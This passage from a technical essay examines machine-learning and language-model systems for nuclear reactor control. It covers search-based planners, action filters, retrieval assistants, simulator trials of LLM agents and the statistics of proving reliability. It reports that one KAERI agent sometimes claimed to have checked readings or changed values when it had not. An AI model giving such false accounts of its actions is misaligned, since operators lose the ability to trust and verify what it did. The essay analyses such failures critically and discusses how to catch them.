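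A program can also search for a good response during an accident. Bae, Jung and Lee (2023), in *NPP Emergency Response Planning Utilizing Tree Search Algorithm and Deep Learning Models*, argue that nobody can write procedures for every combination of events and symptoms. Their program builds a tree in which each point is a state of the plant and each branch is a possible response, much as a chess program considers moves and replies.

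With ten possible actions at each of six decisions, such a tree contains a million sequences. The program therefore uses one network to suggest promising actions and another to estimate how good a state is. If these narrow the choice to three actions at each decision, 729 sequences remain. A third network forecasts how the plant will respond. The researchers tested the method on the compact nuclear simulator, but their conference abstract gives no results.

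The program could find a response to a combination nobody had prepared for. The main risk is that the search, which picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome, will pick one that looks best because its forecast is wrong. If 1% of forecasts are badly over-optimistic, a search through 729 sequences will include about seven of them, and they are likely to rank near the top. A forecaster that is accurate enough for a crew comparing three options may therefore be unsafe for a search through hundreds. If there was time, running the chosen sequence in a full physics code would catch many of these errors, but not those in the code itself.

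A more cautious design leaves the decision to people. The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), a US research project, diagnoses the plant's condition, forecasts what will happen next, compares strategies and recommends one to the operators. In *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model* (2020), Lee built a part of NAMAC that estimates temperatures inside the fuel, which crews can't measure directly. Its training data came from simulations of pump failures at Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a research reactor in Idaho.

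The estimates were within 1% even with 5% random noise in the measurements. They remained good when the pumps' condition was up to 20% outside the training range, but became poor beyond that. This is one of the few experiments in the field to test values outside the training range and show where the estimates became poor.

The most useful input was the flow at one pump. That makes sense when every training accident starts with the pumps, because the flow then largely determines the temperature. If the fuel overheated for another reason, such as an unwanted withdrawal of control rods, the flow might stay normal and the temperature estimate could be far too low. NAMAC would then compare strategies as if the reactor were in much better condition than it was, and its recommendation could look reasonable to the crew.

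### Trials on real machines

The clearest trial on a physical reactor was at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) reported in July that researchers had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically, using a control system spread over three sites. They began with an ordinary digital control loop, then used a reinforcement-learning model to make it more autonomous. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the remote, automatic adjustment as a first for the United States.

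It is unclear how much the learned model decided. Idaho National Laboratory says the model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the model itself simulates the physics. In either case, the trial tested things a simulation leaves out, such as real instruments and delays between distant sites. It did not test emergency control, and the reactor's safety systems kept full control throughout.

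Fusion research has gone further. Nuclear Engineering International describes a controller at the DIII-D facility in San Diego that was trained only on data from past experiments. It could forecast a type of instability in the plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) up to 300 milliseconds ahead and change the operating conditions to prevent it.

Much of the difference comes from the data. When an instability ruins a fusion experiment, the reaction stops and researchers can usually try again, so they have collected real recordings of the failure they want to prevent. Operators of a fission plant can't repeatedly cause loss-of-coolant accidents to collect training data. The DIII-D experiments are good evidence that learned control can work on a complicated physical machine, but they depended on a kind of data that is lacking for reactor emergencies.

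### Limits on a controller's authority

If designers can't show that a learned controller is reliable, they can restrict what it is able to do. One approach is an action filter, which checks each command and changes or blocks those that would break a limit. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, use one for a proposed reactor cooled by molten salt. A reinforcement-learning program requests a power level, and a filter called a reference governor enforces limits on temperatures and pump flow. In its simplest form, a governor works like this:

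approved target = current target + k × (requested target − current target)

The governor approves the largest fraction k of the requested change, from 0 to 1, for which a model of the plant predicts no violation. If the reactor is at 60% power, the program requests 100%, and the model predicts excessive temperatures above 80% power, then k is 0.5 and the governor approves 80%.

The filter's prediction comes from a model, so it can be wrong about the plant in the same way as the program it is checking. Lim and colleagues partly deal with this by correcting their model with measurements as the plant runs. They tested this on a sudden change in conditions, but they had to use a more detailed simulation in place of the plant because no reactor of this type exists. The correction also depends on working instruments and a model that can represent what has gone wrong. If the model has no term for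 a leak, the correction may account for the missing water by adjusting something else.

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, measured how much a check of this kind can help. They trained networks to imitate an optimiser that adjusts a pressurised water reactor's output to demand. The optimiser repeatedly calculates the best sequence of commands that keeps the distribution of power between the top and bottom of the core within a strict limit. They tested four networks on 1,000 simulated 48-hour runs. Acting alone, the networks stayed within the limit for the entire run in 92.2% to 97.8% of runs.

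As with the cooldown rewards, the most accurate network was not the safest. Its commands differed from the optimiser's by an average of 0.68%, and it kept within the limit in 95.3% of runs. Another network's commands differed by an average of 0.78%, but it kept within the limit in 97.8% of runs.

The researchers then gave each network's commands as a first guess to the optimiser, which computed the final commands. Three of the four networks now kept within the limit in every run, and the fourth did so in 99.6% of runs. This cut computing time by only about 15%, compared with a 17-fold speed-up when the networks acted alone. The combined arrangement is clearly better for enforcing a safety limit. But the optimiser relied on the equations of the simulated plant, and the tests included no broken equipment. After a pipe break, those equations would no longer describe the plant correctly, and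 commands that satisfied them could still be unsafe.

Filters are more robust when they rely on a few direct measurements. Dunn's rule of 1978, which allowed operators to stop high-pressure injection only under stated conditions, would work as an action filter. At Three Mile Island it would have blocked the command that uncovered the core, whether it came from the crew or from a program trained on the faulty simulator. The designers would not have needed any examples of a stuck relief valve. In cases like this, a filter can prevent the harm from a gap in the training data without filling the gap. It still needs correct readings, so a similar rule tied to the water gauge at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 could have done harm.

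A filter also can't supply an action that the program doesn't generate. Blocking bad commands is enough during a planned power change, because the reactor can stay at its present power, but after a loss of coolant, doing nothing may be the worst choice.

Fixed protection systems similarly offer less backup for a learned controller in an emergency than in normal running. At PUR-1, they could have shut the reactor down whatever the learned model did, which made the trial safe. In an emergency at a power plant, the reactor has usually tripped before the difficult decisions begin, so another shutdown command would add no protection. Automatic safety injection still offers some protection, but the cooldown program is for cases in which safety injection has failed.

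The last resort is to hand control back to the crew. To do this, the program has to detect when it cannot handle an event, which is the problem of unknown-event detection again. The crew also need time to work out what the program has done and what state the plant is in. Seoung and colleagues note that at a plant with several small reactors, one operator may supervise more than one of them. A program that handles ordinary accidents and hands over unfamiliar ones would give that operator the hardest cases with the least warning. A recommendation system such as NAMAC avoids the sudden handover because the crew make every decision, but it also loses most of the speed and reduction in workload that automation was meant to provide.

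A limit that works as intended can still be wrong for the situation. The cooling limit of 55.6°C an hour protects the vessel and pipes from thermal stress, but if the core is about to be uncovered, cooling faster may be the lesser risk. A filter that always enforces the limit would block faster cooling. Designers can let the program exceed the limit, but only in circumstances they foresee and define. Or they can leave the exception to the crew, who would need a quick way to override the filter.

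## Language models and the gap between public documents and plant conditions

Designers who write an exception into a filter have to foresee when it will apply. Language models might ease this problem because they can follow written instructions and take account of circumstances that nobody listed in advance. But most of the text they learn from describes reactors in general, or one reactor at the time of a report. A crew in an emergency needs to know about its own plant in its present condition.

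### What is public and what the plant keeps

The largest public source on American reactors is ADAMS, the NRC's document system. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* reports that it holds more than three million documents, or roughly 53 million pages, with a history of every US reactor since 1980. The documents include licence applications, inspection findings and licensee event reports. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, began in 2023 by downloading these pages, which The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) describes as publicly available.

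Nuclear plants hold far more documents than ADAMS, the US nuclear regulator's document system. The databases at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California, contain about 2 billion pages, nearly 40 times as many as ADAMS holds for the whole country. One of the plant's vice presidents estimates that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents.

| Information | Who holds it | What a model could learn from public text |
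|---|---|---|
| Regulations, textbooks, generic safety guidance | Regulators, government departments, the IAEA | Nearly all of it |
| Licence documents and event reports | The NRC | Most of it, without protected details |
| Industry event records and technical reports | INPO, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association | Some of it, since much is for members only |
| Current procedures, maintenance history, engineering records | The plant | Excerpts and old versions |
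| Valve positions, equipment out of service, live readings | The plant, from minute to minute | None of it |

In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes INPO's detailed records, which range from the performance of individual components to a plant's power history over the month.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) write in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* that vendor manuals and utility procedures are either proprietary or sparsely indexed, and that utilities routinely forbid staff to send plant text to outside AI services. Some procedures become public as attachments to filings, so a model may have learned an old version of a plant's procedure. This could do more harm than having learned none if the model gives a limit that has since changed.

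US law also forbids publishing certain security information, including the location of some equipment vital to safety. Even without secrecy, valve positions and live readings would be missing from the training data because they change after the data is collected.

Hwang and colleagues also tested one model on the general material. They gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation, 14 past papers of the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, which candidate operators had to pass until the NRC discontinued it in 2022. Each paper has 50 four-choice questions on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, and the pass mark is 80%. The model at first answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed no papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with worked explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, and let it look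 up passages in public handbooks. After these changes, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight papers. This score may be slightly too high, because the researchers removed exam questions from the training set only if the wording was identical, and about five questions on each paper are reworked versions of questions in the bank.

Hwang and colleagues chose a small model because a utility could run it without a network connection and inspect it. Larger models would very likely score higher, but the examination has no questions on site-specific regulations, technical specifications or emergency operating procedures, so even a perfect score would give no information about the fourth and fifth rows of the table.

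### What NIVA does with 53 million pages

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with INPO, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One part answers questions in plain language and another finds relevant past events, and the answers cite the records they come from. A troubleshooting part is still in development. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a source of AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions.

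It is easy to misunderstand what the 53 million pages contributed. Atomic Canyon used them to train FERMI, a family of models that search for text and do not write any. A FERMI model turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software turns the user's question into a vector too, and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is:

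similarity = (q · p) / (length of q × length of p)

Training FERMI on the NRC's pages made it better at finding relevant passages, so a search for a relief valve that stuck open can find a report of a valve that "failed to reseat". A separate language model writes the answer from the passages that the search returns, and FERMI's training did not add the contents of the NRC's pages to that model. Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, quoted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that the wrong content causes language models to hallucinate, or produce false statements that sound right.

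Search by similarity of meaning also does not reliably find the revision in force. Two revisions of a procedure that differ in a single pressure limit will have almost identical vectors, so the software has to check the revision number separately.

NIVA searches NRC guides, Nuclear Energy Institute guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that NIVA also draws on proprietary operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. It therefore gives plant staff much of what the table lists as members-only. Atomic Canyon's related product, Neutron, connects to a plant's records to cover its own procedures and maintenance history.

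Atomic Canyon's announcement does not mention a connection to plant instruments or give an error rate. Austin, who presented the pilot at an NRC symposium in March 2026, marked all the screenshots as unverified output. NIVA looks useful for finding documents, including some that would matter in an emergency, but its developers have not presented it as a tool for managing an emergency.

### Documents, tools and live readings

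Retrieval, the method behind NIVA, gives a model text that it never learned in training. If the library holds the plant's current procedures, retrieval can supply most of the plant documents missing from the training data. But it cannot correct a drawing that nobody updated after the plant was modified.

Tool use closes a different gap by letting a model that is unreliable at arithmetic get the subcooling margin from ordinary software. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs in a fixed format, the software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports that a language model reliably chose the right diagnostic tool and inputs across 60 queries about a nuclear system. This is evidence about the choice of tool, but the answer can still be wrong if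 the tool or the readings it receives are inaccurate.

Live data shows the plant's current state, which no document can. Vendors have begun to sell products that combine it with written records. Nuclearn's Equipment AI, for example, combines sensor data with maintenance records and plant documents to help engineers diagnose alarms, according to a company release that Marlin (2026) reposted on an industry forum as *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight*.

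When the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started, but someone had left the valves between them and the steam generators closed. The plant's rules required those valves to be open, so a model that relied on documents would have assumed they were. The crew took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed, although lights on the panel showed it. A model with a live feed of plant data could have reported it within seconds.

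A live feed would, however, have passed on the error in the relief valve's indicator light. To catch it, the model would have had to compare the light with other evidence, such as the high temperature in the pipe downstream.

A language model today might well make that comparison, since its training text includes accounts of the accident. This gives it an advantage over a classifier trained on a simulator that reproduced the symptom incorrectly. But the advantage comes from a published investigation, so it helps with instrument errors that engineers already understand.

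At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a language model that could search the plant's design documents might have been more useful than one that relied on live data, because the data feed would have been dead. The crew could have learned from the documents that a loss of battery power closes the isolation condenser's valves, and that steam at the vent would show whether the condenser was working. The computer would have needed its own power supply, and someone would have had to think of asking the model about the condenser.

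### Language models that operate a simulated reactor

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) have published a series of experiments with agents, which are language models that can call functions to read and change a plant's settings. All the experiments used simulators. The earlier studies used an IAEA-distributed simulator of a small pressurised water reactor.

*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes an agent built on a language model that the paper does not name. The agent could call two separately trained neural networks, one to diagnose the plant's condition and one to forecast the coolant temperature over the next 140 seconds. In the first test, the agent and a human each started up the reactor ten times. The agent was about 7% faster on average, and its times varied less. In the second test, the agent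 followed a written procedure to lower the power to 90% and bring it back to 100%, with the user approving each step. It sometimes reported that it had checked a reading or changed a value when it had not. When the user told it to try again, it did so.

Only the third test simulated an emergency. The researchers introduced a steam-line break and told the agent to diagnose the plant and start a cooldown if it expected a shutdown. The agent used the diagnostic network to recognise the fault and attempted the cooldown, which failed. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulator's limitations. The agent had little to decide, because the researchers had already told it how to respond.

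The false reports seem more worrying than the failed cooldown. The light at Three Mile Island at least showed that the control system had sent a command, whereas the agent reported actions that nobody had commanded. A crew would need to rely on a record kept by the software that executes the commands and on a fresh reading afterwards. A later journal paper, *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025), tested an agent on an abnormal boron concentration and on writing a new procedure modelled on an existing one.

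These agents waited for a user's command. In *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, Han, Yu and Kim (2025) added a program that raises an alarm if a group of control rods drops to 70 steps or lower, or if the reactor's power reaches 100%. GPT-4o then summarises the problem, proposes a plan and waits for the operator's approval. They tested two scenarios, lowering the rods to 69 steps in one and raising the power to 102% in the other. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of each and never acted before getting approval.

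Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, even if the runs are independent. These runs were nearly repeats, because each scenario used the same disturbance every time and the researchers set the model to vary its output as little as possible. Fixed thresholds detected the problem, so the runs did not test whether the language model could recognise one. The researchers also counted a run as a success without requiring the agent to reread the plant's values after it acted, a check they acknowledge it lacks. The agent also handles one incident at a time, so it may delay or miss an alarm that arrives while it is busy. That would be a serious weakness during a flood of alarms like the one at Three Mile Island.

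In *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on a longer task, a reactor trip followed by a restart, with 26 steps and 66 actions. In 100 runs, a single agent did everything. In another 100, one agent planned, a second approved or rejected the plans, and a third carried them out. They report completion rates of 66.12% for the single agent and 78.46% for the team.

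It is unclear what these percentages measure. Cha and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, but 100 runs that either succeed or fail can't produce 78.46%. Both figures would fit the average share of steps completed. Out of 2,600 steps in 100 runs, that would be 1,719 for the single agent and 2,040 for the team. Fewer runs would then have succeeded than the percentages suggest. The errors were concentrated in steps 14 to 26, and a run that fails there misses at most 13 steps. If no run failed earlier, at least 44 of the team's 100 runs would have failed to account for its 560 missing steps, and at least 68 of the single agent's to account for its 881.

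The two arrangements also failed differently. The single agent lost track of instructions it had retrieved earlier. In the team, the approving agent stopped bad plans, but the planner sometimes ran out of attempts before it produced an acceptable one. A stall is harmless in a restart, but after a loss of coolant it could be as bad as a wrong action.

GPT-4o was nearly two years old when Cha and colleagues published their experiment. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so they would probably lose fewer instructions and complete the restart more often. The experiment is better evidence about the value of a separate approval step than about what current models can do.

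### Checking each action and recording it

A plan can also go out of date between approval and execution. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that checks every step just before the agent carries it out. The first check is whether the equipment works. The second applies fixed safety rules, such as temperature limits, and then has a language model judge the remaining risk. If a step fails either check, the program rewrites that step and keeps the rest of the plan.

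The researchers worked through three cases they had constructed. In the first, the plan passed both checks. In the second, they set the equipment as broken, and the program switched to an alternative. In the third, the plant was unstable, and the program added steps to stabilise it first. The researchers do not name the model or report how often the method succeeds. The checks rely on the plant's own signals, so a broken valve would pass if its signal showed it working. If the program finds no relevant passage in the manuals, the language model writes the replacement step itself. That is most likely in an accident the procedures don't cover, when the crew would have the least basis for judging an invented step.

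*A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026), presented at the PSAM 18 conference in July, focuses on recording what the AI agent does. The researchers turned a procedure into a network of 99 linked points, covering steps, conditions and equipment, and defined 25 permitted actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, proposes an action, and the software checks it and applies it to the simulator only if it passes. The log stores the procedure step, the action, the reason for any rejection, and the state of the plant before and after an accepted action.

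In the published run, a test script produced two accepted actions and four that the software was meant to reject. For instance, the software accepted a feedwater valve setting of 1 and rejected 1.5, because settings run from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues say the run shows that the log works, not how well an agent performs. A log like this would have exposed the false reports in KAERI's first experiment, because the recorded change in the plant takes precedence over the model's explanation.

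One of the rejected actions was a reactor trip, which the software blocked because the current step did not call for it. Blocking it was correct in the test, but in a real control room, operators can trip the reactor whenever they think it necessary. A filter that enforced the procedure this strictly would remove one of the safest options in an unfamiliar event. The group's earlier system, BuildLink, avoided the problem by only giving advice. It retrieved evidence from procedures and more than 600 licensee event reports, according to Park and colleagues' conference slides.

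### Leaving the diagnosis to physics

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a system in which a physics-based tool called PRO-AID makes the diagnosis and GPT-4 only explains it to the operator.

PRO-AID compares readings with equations that hold while the equipment is healthy. In a heat exchanger with the same liquid on both sides, for example, the heat that one side loses should equal the heat that the other gains. In simplified form:

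residual = (hot flow × fall in hot temperature) − (cold flow × rise in cold temperature)

The residual stays near zero unless a sensor or component has a fault. PRO-AID calculates several residuals from different groups of sensors. Each fault moves some of them away from zero but not others, so the pattern points to the cause. Software between PRO-AID and GPT-4 passes on the pattern, the diagnosis and the relevant background.

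The researchers tested the system on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne, not on a reactor. The loop's operators added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero in a pattern that matched a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 named the fault, listed the sensors involved and explained why the other faults did not fit.

This design reduces the need for accident data. Engineers fit PRO-AID's equations to plentiful records of normal operation, then use the equations to work out how each fault would disturb the plant. A mistake by GPT-4 can't change the diagnosis, but it can mislead the person reading the explanation.

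The demonstration was weakest where GPT-4 interpreted readings itself. It correctly judged one sensor faulty and another normal, describing a sudden rise in both the average and the variability of the first sensor's readings and a steady rise in both for the second. These descriptions are similar enough that GPT-4 could have argued just as plausibly for the wrong answer. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release's claim that the intermediate software "acts to eliminate hallucinations", but one fault in one test loop is far too little evidence for that.

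GPT-4 could accept only about 12 pages of text at a time, so the researchers had to limit what they gave it. Current models accept far more, but a better language model would not improve PRO-AID's equations. In a serious accident, water may boil in pipes that normally hold only liquid. Many residuals would then move away from zero at once, and the pattern might not match any fault on the list.

### Average ability and reliability

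Gemma's examination results show how an average can hide unreliability. A candidate with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would reach the pass mark of 40 out of 50 on only about 58% of papers. We would therefore expect a model that averages 79.8% to pass about eight papers in 14, as Gemma did. A candidate with a 90% chance per question would pass 99% of papers but still get one question in ten wrong.

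METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at 80%.

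Requiring four successes in five instead of one in two thus shortens the task by a factor of at least five. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. A curve through these two points is:

odds of success = (16 hours / length of task)^0.83

A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which gives a task length of about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation far outside the range of the two figures. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the same calculation gives less than four minutes.

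Neither figure measures emergency response. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, where a model can usually find what it needs in the files it receives, run its code and correct mistakes. The hours measure how long a task would take a person, not how long a model could run a plant unattended. In a reactor emergency, some readings may be missing or false, the time left to act depends on how fast the water level is falling, and nobody can undo a wrong command once the fuel has melted.

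Judging by the figures, Mythos Preview would probably complete KAERI's restart more often than GPT-4o did, because following a long series of written instructions resembles METR's tasks. The figures give much less reason to expect that it would reject a steady, plausible but false water level, since success in those tasks rarely depends on distrusting an instrument.

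## What would show that such a system is reliable enough

A success rate of 80%, or even 99%, is low for equipment that protects a reactor core. Engineers usually state the requirement as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function fails when needed. They often want it to be 1 in 10,000 or lower. Testing can establish such a figure only under conditions that simulated accidents do not fully meet.

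### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a program has the same chance p of failing each test, and that the result of one test doesn't affect another. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, p could still be above zero. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% bound:

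(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. The 202 accepted forecasts without a failure were therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
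| Above 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

A single failure raises the required number of tests from 30,000 to about 47,400. In practice, developers would retrain the program to fix the fault. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the earlier passes would be evidence about the old version of the program rather than the new one.

Real emergencies are too rare to show that a system is reliable enough. If a program had run alongside every general transient at a US reactor from 1988 to 2022 and never made a mistake, the 3,007 successes would put its failure rate for such events below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The same records contain three steam generator tube ruptures, and three successes would only put its failure rate for ruptures below 63%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 ruptures without a mistake, or 300,000 years of records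 at one rupture every ten years.

Simulators can produce enough tests fairly easily. Simulating the 1,217 accidents in the NPPAD dataset took about 1,350 hours of desktop computing, so 40 such computers could simulate 30,000 accidents in about five weeks. But many of these tests would be near-copies of one another, and the formula counts each one in full even though near-copies add very little evidence.

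### Tests have to resemble real use

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. A claim of dependability therefore has to specify its conditions. The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of cases from which the testers drew their tests.

Suppose one test in a thousand is a large pipe break. A set of 30,000 tests then contains about 30 of them, and even if the system passes all 30, its failure rate for large breaks could be as high as 9.5%. The overall figure of 1 in 10,000 would not show this. Testers can run many more large breaks and weight the results by how often each accident happens in practice, but nobody knows that frequency well for an accident with no recorded cases.

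Events that nobody has thought of cause a worse problem. In their paper on very reliable software, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a cautious way to handle assumptions that may be false, which is to count every violation as a failure. If c is the chance that an emergency falls within the tested range:

chance of failure ≤ c × (bound from tests) + (1 − c)

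If c is 95%, meaning developers are 95% sure that the next emergency will resemble something they simulated, and tests put the failure rate in such emergencies at no more than 1 in 10,000, the upper bound on the overall chance of failure is 5.01%. A million more tests would lower it only to about 5%. To support an overall claim of 1 in 1,000, developers would need c to be more than 99.9%. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the program always fails outside the simulated range. The program may well cope with some of those events, but tests inside the range can't show how often it would.

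More simulation can't measure c either, because someone has to describe an event to simulate it, and the event is then no longer unknown. Withholding known types of event from training doesn't solve this problem, because those types are still known.

A developer in 1978 could have tested a system 30,000 times without a failure on the simulator that trained the Three Mile Island operators and claimed a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even though the simulator's physics and the instructors' idea of a correct action were wrong.

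*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. That leaves doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. For emergency actions, the oracle is a physics code plus someone's judgement of what counts as a good outcome.

### Why very high reliability is so hard to show

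The 1993 paper responded to requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for some aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could know that software met such requirements until it had been in use for a very long time, though they did not claim that such software was impossible to build.

Their main calculation concerns a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about its failure rate, they derive:

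chance of running a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify even odds of another thousand. This observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion. Someone who needs confidence in a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially have that confidence before testing begins.

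Fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units of running time to 74,364, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and it takes another long period without failure to be confident that it hasn't.

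A good development method is not enough to show that a system is reliable either. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, even if the new product is similar to the old ones.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

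Some products reach this level of reliability. The paper gives the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But many copies of the switches were in constant use, so evidence of their reliability accumulated quickly. A program for reactor emergencies would be idle nearly all the time, so evidence would accumulate slowly.

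In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on the reliability that can be claimed for software depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the reading of other writers, who have often cited the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. A few lines of code with no operating system can support a stronger claim than a large, complicated program. By that standard, a neural network with millions of weights is a poor candidate for a strong claim.

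### Replies from outside the test results

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance, since engineers know how a system was built and how similar systems have performed. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement will continue to play a part, and they use an expert's confidence in a claim in their calculations.

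A simple worst case shows why that confidence matters. If an expert is 99% sure that a program fails at most once in 10,000 demands, the remaining 1% might conceal a program that always fails:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The expert can then defend a claim of only about 1 in 100. Most of that figure comes from the 1% doubt, so a stronger claim requires stronger reasons for believing it, not just a smaller number. For conventional protection equipment, those reasons include decades of operation and designs that engineers can follow line by line. A learned system for reactor emergencies has neither, and good results from AI in other fields are weak evidence because the hardest conditions it would face are specific to reactors.

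A second reply is to use several different systems, so that one can cover for another. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. But some cases are harder than others. Suppose 99% of accidents are easy and neither program ever fails on them, while each fails on 10% of the hard ones. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall. The chance that both fail is:

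0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

That is a hundred times worse than the result of the simple multiplication, even though the programs fail independently on each hard case. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that using separately written versions of ordinary software also improved reliability by much less than independence would predict. Two networks trained on the same simulator would probably do even worse. Pairing a learned program with a fixed rule based on different instruments is more promising.

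A third method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design has a stated property. It suits small functions with clear limits. For example, engineers could prove that a filter never passes a command to reduce injection unless the measured subcooling margin is above a set value. The proof would cover every possible output of the neural network, including outputs that no test had produced. It would not cover a false temperature reading or show that the set value was right. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the plant.

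Proof can still support a reliability figure in an indirect way. Littlewood and Strigini now distinguish the chance that a program contains no design faults at all from the rate at which a faulty one fails. This helps when a simple, possibly perfect system backs up a complicated one. If the complicated system fails on 1 in 100 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has any fault, then:

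chance that both fail ≤ 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

Multiplying the two figures is reasonable here because a design either has a fault or does not, whichever accident occurs, so hard cases do not create the dependence found between two fallible programs. But both figures must be sound, and a misunderstanding shared by both design teams, or a gauge that feeds both systems, would undermine the result.

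### A modest claim among several layers

The most practical reply is to ask less of the learned system. Defence in depth means placing several separate protections between a fault and a release of radioactivity, so that no single one has to be extremely reliable. In simplified form:

frequency of core damage = frequency of the initiating event × chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed

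Tube ruptures occur at a rate of 0.00178 per reactor year. If the automatic systems and the crew together fail to protect the core in one of every 1,000 ruptures, ruptures lead to core damage about once in 560,000 reactor years. A learned system that protected the core in nine out of ten of those failures would reduce this to once in 5.6 million reactor years. Showing that the system fails no more than 1 time in 10 requires only 29 tests without a failure.

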